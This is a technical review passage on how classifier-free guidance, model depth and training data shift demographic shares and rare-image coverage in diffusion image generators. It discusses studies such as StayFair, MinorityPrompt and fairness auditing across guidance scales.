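Other researchers have reported amplification in models that use no guidance. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained face generators that receive neither a prompt nor a label. For one dataset, women made up 55.3 per cent of the training images and 58 per cent of the generated ones. For another, which contained only faces labelled Black or White, the White share rose from 57.5 to 66 per cent and the male share from 51.4 to 54 per cent. The race classifier was 97 per cent accurate on real faces, so errors at that rate could explain at most about 3 points of the 8.5-point rise in the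 White share.

The majority grew in all three cases, but balanced training data gave less consistent results. With equal numbers of women and men, models trained on 300 or 10,000 faces from the first dataset produced mostly women, while one trained on 1,000 produced more men. Models trained on 700 or 5,000 faces stayed closer to balance. A balanced dataset has no majority to amplify, so these shifts must have another cause, such as the particular faces in each sample or the course of training.

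In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) linked the effect to the network's design. They trained generators on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into more abstract features. Men appear in 41.7 per cent of the training images. The table gives their share of 10,000 generated images and a measure of how much the generated images differ from one another.

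| Encoding blocks | Men | Variety (LPIPS, higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% | 22.9 |
| 2, with a larger network | 40.9% | 23.3 |
| 3 | 39.2% | 23.2 |
| 4 | 37.2% | 25.7 |
| 5 | 30.4% | 28.0 |
| 6 | 28.9% | 29.1 |

The deepest model lost almost 13 points, a larger shift than many that auditors attribute to guidance. Depth seems to matter more than size, since the larger two-block network stayed close to the training share. Tests on handwritten sixes and nines, mixed in proportions from 60/40 to 90/10, showed the same pattern. Variety increased as the share of men fell, so auditors who measured only variety would have rated the most skewed model best.

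Hakemi and colleagues explain the result by comparing a diffusion model to a vote among similar training images. In their account, more abstract features make the model draw on a wider range of images, among which the majority usually wins. For instance, a minority that makes up 30 per cent of the images would win the vote in only about 22 per cent of random groups of three. The analogy shows how averaging could enlarge a majority, but a diffusion model doesn't decide each image by a vote. Its training rewards it for reproducing the actual proportions, whatever its depth.

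Another experiment on CelebA found much smaller shifts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, also trained models without prompts or guidance and generated 10,000 images from each. The average shift from the real images was 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, such as being male, and 3.25 points for attributes that form a spectrum, such as "young" or "big nose". Many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line on the spectrum attributes, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

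The larger of Zhang and colleagues' models also shifted less than the smaller one. This need not contradict the finding on depth, because they made the network wider, not deeper. The larger two-block network in the other experiment did not worsen amplification either. Together, the results show that bigger models do not always amplify more. They leave open whether depth itself causes amplification or whether the deeper models needed different training.

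The length of training can also matter. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) describes a toy model of two clusters in which the larger held 80 per cent of the data. The larger cluster's share of the generated samples approached 80 per cent only once the network had learned the imbalance. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller face model, the shifts grew late in training although image quality barely changed. A developer who stops training when the pictures look best may therefore not get the most accurate shares.

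### From coloured digits to people

Background colour in the digit experiments is an unusually simple feature, unrelated to the digit's shape. A person's apparent sex, however, comes with differences in hair, clothes and setting. Guidance acts on all of these at once, and some pictures of women may fit a prompt much better than others. The relationship between shares with and without guidance could therefore be weaker for people.

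To test more realistic images, Kim and colleagues guided a CelebA face model with a classifier for "smiling" or "blond hair". Between w = 0 and w = 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points for smiling faces and 39.2 for blond ones. They then guided the same model with a new classifier, trained so that its scores were distributed similarly for women and men. The ranges shrank to 3.5 and 12.4 points, so the first classifier accounted for much of the variation, as it had with the digits.

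Those ranges overstate the distortion. At w = 0, this face model generates faces without regard to hair colour. Most blond people in CelebA are women, and blond men make up only 0.86 per cent of its images. The share of women should therefore rise as soon as the classifier takes effect, even without distortion. Comparing w = 1 with the higher scales would separate this expected change from the effect of excessive guidance.

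The effect sizes also depend on conditions that do not hold for web-scale models. The digit model of Kim and colleagues was trained on data in which exactly half the images were red, so the correct share of red images for an empty label was known. For a commercial generator, the corresponding share of women has to be estimated. The small models also take only ten digits or two age groups as input, while a text-to-image model takes sentences, and rewording the prompt can change its shares before guidance has any effect. The lawyer experiment did use a web-scale model, but with a single prompt and no known training share, so it shows that the number of steps can change the skew but not whether any setting amplified it.

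## Changing only the guidance scale in text-to-image models

Anyone with a large text-to-image model's weights can change only the guidance scale and count the people from each group in the pictures. If a group's share changes by more than chance would explain, the scale caused the change. This test works even though each group's share of the training data is known less exactly than in a set of coloured digits. Kim and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a version of FLUX.2, published the results in May 2026, and revised them in October with new figures. They also changed the empty prompt to find out why the shares move.

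### Splitting a gap at a reference scale

A gap can be divided into model bias, which is present at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias, which is added by moving away from that scale. The split depends on which scale is the reference. Suppose women make up 34 per cent of the engineers a generator depicts at w = 1, 24 per cent at w = 2 and 16 per cent at its default of w = 4. Against a target of 50 per cent, the gap at the default scale is −34 points. Model bias accounts for −16 of those points if the reference is w = 1 and −26 if it is w = 2, and guidance bias accounts for the rest.

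| Reference scale | Women at that scale | Model bias | Guidance bias at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | −16 points | −18 points |
| 2 | 24% | −26 points | −8 points |
| 4 | 16% | −34 points | 0 points |

Guidance accounts for just over half of the gap in the first row and none of it in the last, although both rows use the same images. Only the first row measures the full effect of switching guidance on. The lowest scale tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 2.5, so any effect of guidance between 1 and 2.5 is counted as model bias.

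Model bias and guidance bias can also have opposite signs. If a generator produces 60 per cent women at w = 1 and 50 per cent at its default of w = 4, its model bias is +10 points and its guidance bias is −10. Its output is balanced at the default setting but becomes unbalanced when a user lowers the guidance. Kim and colleagues found occupations for which stronger guidance moved the share of women closer to 50 per cent.

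### The sweep across five scales

Kim and colleagues used prompts from the study by Seshadri and colleagues, covering 33 of its occupations, each in the same four wordings. For each prompt, they generated 100 images with each of three random seeds at each of five guidance scales, or 198,000 images per model. Only the FLUX.2 sweep started at w = 1. The FLUX.2 version was a 9-billion-parameter base model that still makes separate predictions with and without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 30 steps throughout, and the other models used 28.

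Software discarded pictures without a detectable person, and CLIP labelled the rest as male or female. The team dropped any label with a confidence below 0.7. This filter could affect the comparison, because pictures made with very little guidance are often poor. If it removes a larger fraction of women than men at one guidance scale, the measured share of women falls at that scale even if the model generates the same share as before.

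On FLUX.2, the share of women varied across the five guidance scales by an average of 15.9 percentage points from lowest to highest. Part of that may be chance. Even if the probability of generating a woman for an occupation stayed at 10 per cent, samples of 100 independent images at each scale would show an average range of about 7 points.

The ranges were smaller on the two Stable Diffusion models. In the first version of the paper, they averaged 9.0 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.6 on Stable Diffusion 3. The sweeps on these models left out the lowest scales, so these figures understate the full effect of guidance.

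The changes followed a regular pattern that chance would not produce. For each model, the researchers plotted the share of women at the highest scale against the share at the lowest, both as log-odds. A straight line for each model explained between 88 and 96 per cent of the variation between combinations of occupation and wording. An occupation's share of women at the lowest scale therefore largely determines its share at the highest, as the log-odds formula predicts.

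### Why male majorities grow more often than female ones

Official US workforce figures exist for 25 of the 33 occupations. With four prompt wordings per occupation, this gives 52 cases in which men are the real-world majority and 48 in which women are. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority's share in 50 of the male-majority cases (96.2 per cent) but in only 19 of the female-majority cases (39.6 per cent).

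Girrbach and colleagues, among others, had attributed a similar imbalance in finished pictures to the model's own bias towards men. Kim and colleagues trace it to the unconditional branch. In FLUX.2, women make up an estimated 63 per cent of that branch's output, so guidance increases the share of women only in occupations that start above that figure.

The workforce figures give a rough check on how much this can explain. Women make up between 50 and 60 per cent of US photographers, professors, accountants and painters. If FLUX.2's unguided pictures matched the workforce exactly, guidance would reduce the share of women in only these four of the 12 female-majority occupations, because they fall below the 63 per cent line. But guidance failed to strengthen the female majority in about 60 per cent of cases rather than a third, so FLUX.2 must already show too few women in several other occupations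 before guidance has much effect. The lean towards men in the prompted pictures and towards women in the unconditional branch probably both contribute.

To test their explanation, the team shifted the empty prompt towards "male" on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 and changed nothing else in the model. The imbalance between male and female occupations shrank, and the dividing line moved back towards 50 per cent. The prompted predictions had not changed, so a skew in them cannot explain this result.

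On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the dividing line is below 50 per cent, so the share of women can rise with guidance in some occupations with a slight male majority. Kim and colleagues suggest that the unconditional branch learned a bias towards men from the LAION training images. The pattern is noisier than on the other models, perhaps because the low scales are missing and the model was fine-tuned several times.

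Neither developer has published its training data or method, so it is unknown why the newer models' branches lean towards women. The developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective to include more women. If so, the correction has partly backfired, because adding women to the unconditional branch makes guidance push harder towards men, and the pictures may become more male at the scales people use. The FLUX.2 results fit this account, since occupations that began with a similar share of women on both models ended with fewer women on FLUX.2 than on Stable Diffusion 3. But the two sweeps cover different scales, and the one on Stable Diffusion 3 skipped the first step up from w = 1.

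The dividing line also helps explain why small changes in wording matter so much. Suppose one wording for an occupation gives 58 per cent women without guidance, another gives 68 per cent, and the dividing line is at 63 per cent. By the log-odds formula, the shares at w = 3 would be 48 and 77 per cent, widening the gap from 10 points to 29. Kim and colleagues found occupations for which the four neutral wordings gave sharply different shares and guidance moved those shares in different directions.

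### Race does not follow the majority

For race, the team used Stable Diffusion 3 and had CLIP classify each person as White, Black, Asian or Indian. In images of authors, the largest group gained share at the expense of a smaller one. In images of singers and scientists, a smaller group gained share and the largest lost it. In images of photographers, two groups gained share. Guidance therefore did not favour the majority in several of these occupations.

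The guidance formula for several groups allows all these outcomes, but these labels should be read more cautiously than the gender labels. CLIP assigned every person to the most likely of the four groups, with no minimum confidence, and none of the groups was for Hispanic people. High guidance scales also oversaturate colours, which could alter the apparent skin tone, and therefore the label, without changing who the picture depicts.

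### Moving the empty prompt

StayFair, the correction that Kim and colleagues propose, acts only on the empty prompt. The text encoder turns "male" and "female" into two embeddings, and the difference between them gives a direction from one gender to the other. StayFair moves the embedding of the empty prompt along this direction:

E(∅_c) = E(∅) + α · d

E(∅) is the embedding of the ordinary empty prompt, d is the direction from "female" to "male" scaled to a standard length, and α is the distance to move. The subscript c means that each prompt gets its own α. Guidance still subtracts the empty-prompt prediction from the prompted one, but the empty prompt's embedding is now shifted along d.

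If a prompt for a lawyer gives 30 per cent women without guidance and the unconditional branch gives 63 per cent, the difference between the two predictions includes a strong push towards men. Moving the empty prompt towards "male" until the unconditional branch also gives about 30 per cent women removes most of that push. The predictions still differ in law books, suits and everything else that distinguishes a picture of a lawyer from one generated without a prompt, so guidance still strengthens the match with the prompt.

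As the researchers changed α, the slope of women's share against guidance scale gradually reversed. Pictures that started from the same noise often kept their setting and changed only the person's apparent gender. The unconditional branch can therefore control which gender guidance favours. This does not prove that the branch's original bias caused the original drift, because a strong enough adjustment can cancel a drift from any source. The shift in the dividing line is stronger evidence, as is the digit experiment, in which reversing the classifier reversed the amplification.

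Perturbed-attention guidance, another form of guidance, offers some support. It compares the prompted prediction with a weakened prediction for the same prompt, so both predictions carry much the same gender associations. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its range across scales was 6.4 points, close to StayFair's. But its images matched the prompt less well, with a CLIP score of 25.4 against 27.6 for both StayFair and ordinary guidance. Its strength setting also uses a different scale, from 1 to 4 in this test, so the ranges aren't directly comparable.

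With StayFair, the average range on FLUX.2 fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points. The average distance from an even split remained large, because flattening a curve doesn't lift it. The first version of the paper gives a sense of the proportions:

| Model | Average distance from 50%, ordinary guidance | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.7 points | 28.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 39.2 points | 34.8 points |

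A distance of about 35 points from equal shares corresponds to a split of 85 to 15. Most of the gap therefore remains after the correction, although some of what remains may be due to guidance below the lowest scale tested.

Finding the right α takes a lot of computation. For the main results, the team tried a series of values for each prompt and compared the resulting curves. A quicker version generates five pictures at the lowest scale and five at the highest, counts the women, and looks up an α that worked for similar prompts. Five pictures is such a small sample that, if the true share of women is 20 per cent, about a third of samples will contain none. The quick version sometimes chose a correction of the wrong size or even in the wrong direction, which can worsen the bias. The effect of a given α also varied between random seeds.

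### Models corrected at a single scale

Developers who try to make a model fair usually measure the result at one guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two fairness corrections to Stable Diffusion 1.5, both set up for w = 7.5. Unified Concept Editing directly adjusts the layers through which the text influences the picture. The other method generates pictures, classifies the people in them, and fine-tunes the text encoder to bring the demographic shares closer to a target.

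Both models drifted as the scale moved away from 7.5. The average range was 13.2 points for the edited model and 19.3 for the fine-tuned one, compared with the 9.0 points first reported for ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. A model brought close to an even split has more room to drift, since halving a group's odds lowers its share from 50 to 33 per cent, but from 10 to only 5 per cent. The wider ranges therefore don't necessarily mean that the corrections made guidance more biased.

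The researchers tried to correct the model at every guidance scale. They trained a separate version of the fine-tuned model for each scale, and also a single version on randomly chosen scales.

| Fine-tuned model | Average distance from 50% | Average range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at w = 7.5 | 14.1 points | 19.3 points |
| One model, random scales | 16.5 points | 12.0 points |
| A separate model for each scale | 13.6 points | 17.9 points |
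| Trained at w = 7.5, with StayFair | 13.8 points | 9.4 points |

Training on random scales flattened the curve but left the model further from balance on average. The separate models were each a little better balanced, but one might show too many women and the next too few, so a user who changed the scale would still see the shares jump. For concept editing, random scales brought no improvement, and separate edits increased the range to 30.6 points.

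StayFair leaves a corrected model alone at its reference scale and acts only on the distance from it:

ε̂ = ε_fair(x, c) + (w − 7.5) · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅_c)]

The first term is the corrected model's prediction at w = 7.5. The second term uses the shifted empty prompt. It is zero at w = 7.5 and grows as w moves away from that value in either direction. With this formula, the range fell to 9.4 points for the fine-tuned model and 7.6 for the edited one. The corrected prediction stays the same, so the reduction must come from the guidance term.

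### Faces guided by a classifier

StayFair also has a version for classifier guidance, which has no empty prompt to adjust. Kim and colleagues used this version in their CelebA experiment, where changing the classifier greatly reduced the shift in women's share. The classifier learns to recognise smiling or blond hair, but is penalised during training if its scores for women and men are distributed differently. The penalty is the average difference between the two groups' scores when they are paired to make the differences as small as possible. It compares only pictures with similar amounts of noise, because a classifier is less certain about noisier ones.

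Two established fairness methods provide a useful comparison. One makes the training sample contain each group equally often. The other concentrates training on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Neither requires the whole distribution of scores to match, which is the condition that Kim and colleagues' theorem calls for. The first version of the paper reports these ranges in the share of women between w = 0 and w = 13:

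| Classifier | Smiling | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.3 points | 33.6 points |
| Groups sampled equally | 6.3 points | 23.4 points |
| Focus on the worst-handled group | 7.8 points | 21.1 points |
| Matched score distributions (StayFair) | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |

Balancing the training groups helped, but matching the scores helped much more, especially for blond hair, where guidance with the ordinary classifier greatly reduces the share of men. The ranking of the methods is more dependable than the exact figures, because the October revision gives higher ranges for both the ordinary classifier and StayFair, and each share in the first version is based on only 128 images. The quality of the faces did not suffer, as FID against reference images with balanced groups improved from 18.0 to 16.7 for smiling and from 22.7 to 19.7 for blond hair.

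The theorem concerns the distribution that guidance aims for, but the sampler's output does not match that distribution. The revised paper proves that matched scores also keep group shares constant in the actual output, but only when the data follow a single normal distribution and the logarithm of the guidance signal changes linearly, so the evidence for real networks comes from the experiment.

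### Weaker text guidance and its cost

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could reduce gender skew just by lowering the guidance scale. They generated 1,000 Stable Diffusion images at each of five scales for doctors, chief executives, nurses and teachers. As the scale fell, the majority gender's share fell in both the male-dominated and the female-dominated jobs, but the images also matched the prompt less well.

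The team measured how well each picture matched its prompt using the CLIP score, which is the similarity CLIP computes between the two. If CLIP gives pictures of men higher scores than pictures of women for "a photo of a CEO", the average score will fall as more women appear, even when every picture shows a convincing chief executive. The fall may therefore overstate how much worse the pictures match their prompts. It is probably not entirely an artefact, though, because strong guidance is what makes these models follow their prompts.

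Adding random noise to the text embedding during the early steps similarly reduced the majority's share for both gender and race, and more noise reduced it further, but some pictures no longer matched the prompt. The exceptions to this reduction were prompts that had only a mild skew to begin with. For teachers on Stable Diffusion XL, the noise made the gender imbalance worse, so weakening the text's influence does not always move a model towards equal shares.

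Two further experiments show that the starting noise and the prompt used early in sampling affect a person's apparent gender. In the first, the researchers generated pictures of female chief executives, added enough noise to use them as starting noise, and then removed the noise using the neutral prompt "a photo of a CEO". Women appeared more often than from fresh noise. The researchers conclude that the starting points that lead to minority images cluster together. Faint traces of the original pictures may also have survived the noise, but even then the experiment shows that a slight difference at the start can determine a person's apparent gender. In the second, they used a prompt such as "a photo of a female CEO" for the first part of sampling and the neutral prompt for the rest. The longer the first part lasted, the more women appeared.

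These results led Kim and colleagues to a method they call weak guidance. It chooses a gender at random and adds it to the text embedding only after the marker that ends the prompt, where it interferes less with the prompt's own words. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women among doctors rose from 8.1 to 33.4 per cent. Across eight strongly skewed professions, the average distance from an even split fell from 40.3 to 16.7 points. The CLIP score for ordinary captions hardly changed, at 26.6 compared with 26.4. The model can therefore produce many more minority images without the general loss of prompt match seen at low guidance scales.

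How well weak guidance works also depends on the scale. StayFair tested it at five scales and found that it worked poorly at low ones, because it relies on ordinary guidance to amplify the added gender. The method of Friedrich and colleagues, which adds a separate push towards one gender, failed at high scales, where the text guidance outweighed that push. With a matching shift of the empty prompt, the average distance from balance fell from 6.6 to 2.9 points for weak guidance and from 5.4 to 3.8 for Friedrich and colleagues' method.

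### Auditing many scales at lower cost

Testing a prompt at eight scales takes eight times as many images as testing it at one. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose replacing most of the image generation with a small predictive model. They first run Stable Diffusion 1.5, decode the unfinished image after each of its 50 steps, and use CLIP to score how masculine the person looks, from 0 to 1. The predictive model, a transformer, learns from these sequences of scores how the score tends to change from step to step at a given guidance scale. It can then produce new sequences without generating any images.

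The team trained the predictor on scales 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and tested it on eight others, from 2 to 20, with three prompts: a portrait of a lawyer, a friendly librarian among bookshelves and a lead scientist in a laboratory. For each of the 24 combinations, they measured the distance between the predicted and real distributions of final scores. The distances ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. In 18 cases, the distance was no larger than could easily occur between two random samples of the real scores. The largest distance was for the scientist prompt at scale 20, far beyond the training scales.

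Once trained, the predictor takes 0.259 seconds per sample, compared with 5.035 seconds for a complete image, so it is 19.4 times faster. But each prompt needs its own predictor, trained and checked on 6,000 full runs, which would take more than eight hours at the quoted speed. An auditor would have to draw over 6,300 further samples for the same prompt before saving any time. The method therefore makes much more sense for examining one prompt at many guidance scales than for covering hundreds of occupations.

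Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair by changing only the guidance scale. They measured the largest distance between the average score and 0.5 at any scale and allowed a tolerance of 0.10.

| Prompt | Largest distance, ordinary guidance | Largest distance, StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.26 | outside the tolerance |
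| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.44 | outside the tolerance |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.14 | inconclusive |

StayFair brought the images of lawyers much closer to gender balance but barely improved those of librarians, whom the model showed mostly as women at every guidance scale. A correction to guidance cannot remove a skew that is present at every scale, which agrees with the original study.

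The intervals allow for sampling error but not for the predictor's errors, which for the scientist prompt were nearly as large as the tolerance. The average score also can't be read as a group's share of the images, because an average of 0.5 could result from equal numbers of men and women or from uncertain CLIP classifications. The scientist prompt may produce such uncertainty because it includes goggles, which hide part of the face. Gupta and Brown found that women made up at most 18 per cent of the scientists generated by four Stable Diffusion models. The near balance in this audit may come from the longer prompt, but an auditor would need to look at the images to rule out uncertain labels.

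## Rare categories and unusual images

The experiments on guidance scale mostly counted women and men, both of whom appear in a vast number of training photographs. Generators also do poorly on subjects unrelated to social groups, such as uncommon birds, odd combinations of objects and unusual photographs of ordinary things. In an example from *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025), models usually draw "a bird" well, but "a Mountain Bluebird" often comes out blurred or wrong.

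The mountain bluebird is a rare category. If the training data contains only a few pictures of it, the model has little to learn from, and changing the sampler settings cannot make up for that. A dog seen from directly below is an unusual image of a common category. A perfect model sampled without guidance would produce this view as often as it occurs among the dog pictures in the training data. If the view appears less often, the sampler may be responsible as well as the data.

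### Categories with few training images

*Nightshade* (2023), a paper about tampering with training data, counts concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million captioned images. More than 92 per cent of the concepts each appear in less than 0.2 per cent of the images, even when images with related captions are included. A concept with such a small share can still have many examples, since 0.2 per cent of this dataset is 1.2 million images.

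How well a model handles a concept depends on how many training images show it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a log-linear relationship, in which each tenfold increase in the number of images adds about the same amount to the model's score. Going from 100 images to 1,000 would then help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The score was accuracy for models that match pictures with text, and an estimate of how attractive the picture looks for text-to-image models. A text-to-image model could therefore score well with an attractive picture of the wrong subject.

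*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to measuring underrepresentation. The researchers used a network that breaks images into recurring visual features, and compared how strongly each feature appeared in real and generated images. Across four generators, features that were rare in real images tended to show larger mismatches, especially features the generators suppressed. The feature frequencies come from a collection of natural images that may differ from each generator's training data, and the correlation may have other causes.

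Generated images of rare classes also lose variety. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) examines models trained on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and many classes have few. The researchers searched 1,000 generated images for those closest to a training picture from a rare class. With an ordinary diffusion model, the closest images were nearly identical to the training picture, while a training method designed for rare classes gave more varied results. If the same happens with people, a group with few training pictures would look too uniform even when a user asks for it by name. That could contribute to the similarity Mucher and colleagues found among generated Black faces, although they did not examine the training data.

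A combination can be rare even if each of its parts is common. According to *RADIANCE* (2026), models overfit to things that often occur together and drift away from unusual compositions. One remedy, R2F, replaces the rare words with related, more common ones for part of the sampling process and then returns to the original prompt. A request for a furry frog might start as a request for a furry animal. Kim and colleagues similarly began with "a female CEO" and then switched to the neutral prompt, which produced more women. In both cases, the early steps fix features of the image that would often have been different under the later prompt alone.

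Some developers now treat the long tail of rare concepts mainly as a data problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles both text and images, describes web data as heavy with generic portraits and common objects. Its developers rebalanced their data to cover a wider range of concepts, producing a set of about 300 million image–text pairs. For a related image generator, the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training small add-on networks on the few available examples of rare concepts, generating synthetic pictures with them, and mixing a small proportion of these into the training data. The developers report better results on rare categories without a loss of diversity. However, the synthetic pictures of a concept can add only as much variety as the add-on network has learned, even if they greatly increase the number of examples.

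### Scoring and steering towards unusual images

Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, studied unusual images within the data a model already has. They define a minority sample as an image in a low-density region, meaning a part of the data where few similar images lie. Their minority score measures how badly a diffusion model reconstructs an image:

score(x₀) = average of d(x₀, x̂₀)

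To compute it, they add a lot of noise to a clean image x₀ and have the model estimate the original in a single step, which gives x̂₀. The function d measures the difference between x₀ and x̂₀, and the average is over different draws of noise.

The score works because the best single-step estimate is an average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, and common images dominate that average. Suppose 10 per cent of faces have glasses, and one number in the image is 1 with glasses and 0 without. If the noise hides everything, the best estimate of that number is 0.1 for every face, so the squared error is 0.01 for a face without glasses and 0.81 for a face with them. On CelebA, ordinary frontal faces got low scores, while faces with glasses or hats got high ones.

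Minority guidance uses these scores to steer the sampler. Um and colleagues score every training image, sort the images into levels from most common to most unusual, and train a classifier to predict the level from a noisy image. They then use ordinary classifier guidance to steer towards one of the more unusual levels. Steering towards the most common level instead concentrated the generated images in dense regions, and stronger guidance concentrated them further. As in the experiment with reversed colour classifiers, the direction of the effect depends on what the guidance steers towards.

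The team compared the generated images with only the most unusual real images, chosen by each image's distance to its nearest neighbours. The table gives recall and a version of FID, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | FID, ordinary sampling | FID, minority guidance | Recall, ordinary sampling | Recall, minority guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 75.05 | 26.98 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 62.83 | 41.52 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
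| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 17.41 | 13.83 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Brain scans | 21.71 | 19.73 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Minority guidance brought the output closer to the unusual images on all four datasets, but on bedrooms it covered less of their variety. The figures don't show that ordinary sampling underrepresents unusual images. Even a perfect copy of the whole dataset would score badly against its most unusual part, because most of the copy would be ordinary. Minority guidance deliberately produces unusual images more often than they occur in the data, which improves its score in this comparison.

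### Unusual by which standard?

In *Boost-and-Skip*, Um, Kim and Ye (2025) found a method that needs less computation and no classifier. They start from stronger noise than usual, which puts more runs at unlikely starting points, and skip the first few steps, which would otherwise erase most of the difference. The sampler must also add fresh noise between steps, because a deterministic one carries the excess noise through to the finished picture. On CelebA, FID against the unusual images fell from 75.41 to 19.79.

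Their toy example suggests that ordinary sampling, without guidance, may lose rare images. The data formed two circles, one with a tenth as many points as the other, and sampling put even fewer points on the rare circle than the data did. Tiwary and colleagues saw no such loss in their test with two clusters, so the loss may depend on the shape of the data or on how well the network has learned it.

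In Pfrommer and colleagues' exact solution, the smaller cluster loses share as guidance rises, but multiplying the starting noise by √w would restore that share exactly at every guidance scale. When they tried this on real image models, the pictures had severe flaws because the networks had never trained on such noise. Still, the pictures from ordinary noise were more uniform in layout and style than those from the stronger noise.

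Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, argue that earlier methods use the wrong standard. An image can be unusual for a particular generator, such as a dog on a white background, without being unusual in the world. They measure rarity with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million varied images. Their score is

JS(x) = Σ log σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the network's Jacobian, which describe how strongly small changes to the image x alter its embedding. Earlier research found that the score tends to be higher for common kinds of image. Among the 25 images that this score ranked as rarest in the CIFAR-10 test set, 60 per cent showed birds, many of them ostriches, and 24 per cent showed planes, including stealth aircraft. The nearest-neighbour measure picked images scattered across many classes.

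Their sampler, JEPA guidance, pushes half-finished images towards lower scores. Changing the standard reverses the ranking of the older methods on CelebA:

| Sampler | FID, unusual by nearest neighbours | FID, unusual by DINOv2 | Coverage, unusual by DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.41 | 12.11 | 0.97 |
| Minority guidance | 27.32 | 58.27 | 0.37 |
| Stronger starting noise | 19.79 | 67.10 | 0.72 |
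| JEPA guidance | – | 8.50 | 0.98 |

The nearest-neighbour column comes from Um and colleagues and the other two from Park and Um. By the newer standard, both older methods did much worse than ordinary sampling. JEPA guidance did best, but it has an advantage because the same score steers the sampler and selects the reference images. Ordinary sampling reached a coverage of 0.97, so it missed few of these unusual faces, although coverage does not measure how often they appeared. DINOv2's training images are also a skewed sample of the world.

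### Adjusting the prompt during sampling

Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, adapted the idea to written prompts. Their method, MinorityPrompt, adds an invented word to the end of the prompt and changes that word's embedding while the sampler runs. At every third step, the program estimates the finished picture using the extended prompt. It then adds noise to this estimate and reconstructs it using the user's original prompt. A large difference between the reconstruction and the estimate indicates that the picture is unlikely for that prompt, so the program adjusts the invented word's embedding to increase the difference. The user's own words keep their original embeddings, which helps the picture match the prompt.

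They tested the method on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table compares it with ordinary sampling and with CADS, a method by Sadat and colleagues that adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gradually removes the noise during sampling. Pictures with a lower log-likelihood are more unusual for the model.

| Model and sampler | Log-likelihood | Recall | Coverage |
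|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 1.037 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS | 1.013 | 0.635 | 0.739 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, MinorityPrompt | 0.897 | 0.623 | 0.733 |
| SDXL-Lightning, ordinary | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.669 |
| SDXL-Lightning, CADS | 0.602 | 0.618 | 0.656 |
| SDXL-Lightning, MinorityPrompt | 0.546 | 0.658 | 0.577 |

MinorityPrompt made the generated images more unusual but did not improve coverage of real photographs. On SDXL-Lightning, a distilled model that runs in four steps, recall rose while coverage fell sharply. Naeem and colleagues showed that a few isolated or malformed images can inflate recall, so the higher recall may not mean more useful variety.

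Um and Ye say that text-to-image models concentrate on high-density regions largely because of guidance. Their comparison does not test this, because it uses only one guidance scale for each model: 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, and 1 for SDXL-Lightning. The claim is also only roughly true in theory. Guidance favours images that are more likely with the prompt than without it, which can raise a minority's share. In Chidambaram and colleagues' examples, it pushes samples to the edge of a class instead of its densest part. Even the SDXL-Lightning result, at w = 1, is weak evidence about guidance, because a distilled model can inherit a skew from a guided one.

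As a side effect, the method changed who appeared in the sample pictures. For example, "man" no longer always produced a young man, and "woman" no longer always produced a white woman. Park and Um show similar changes on SDXL-Lightning, including older women in military clothing and Black baseball players. This is plausible because if a model nearly always draws young men, a picture of an older man is unlikely, and a search for unlikely pictures may find one. The search may equally find an elaborate jacket or a cluttered room. Both papers illustrate the demographic changes with selected pictures, which cannot show how much any group's share changed.

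### Keeping variety under guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet tests varied guidance strength within one model, unlike the comparisons of minority samplers. Recall roughly halved as guidance grew stronger, but they did not measure the shares of different groups of people. Several later methods aim to reduce this loss of recall, and they could affect a group's share in different ways.

CADS weakens the prompt's influence early in sampling. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Um and Ye found that CADS reduced the similarity between pictures generated together for the same prompt from 0.616 to 0.549, but recall also fell, from 0.639 to 0.598. A version of their own method designed to make the pictures in a batch less alike reached a similarity of 0.544 with a recall of 0.632. Pictures can therefore become more varied without covering more of the variety in real photographs. Neither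 measure shows whether the added variety is in the people or the background.

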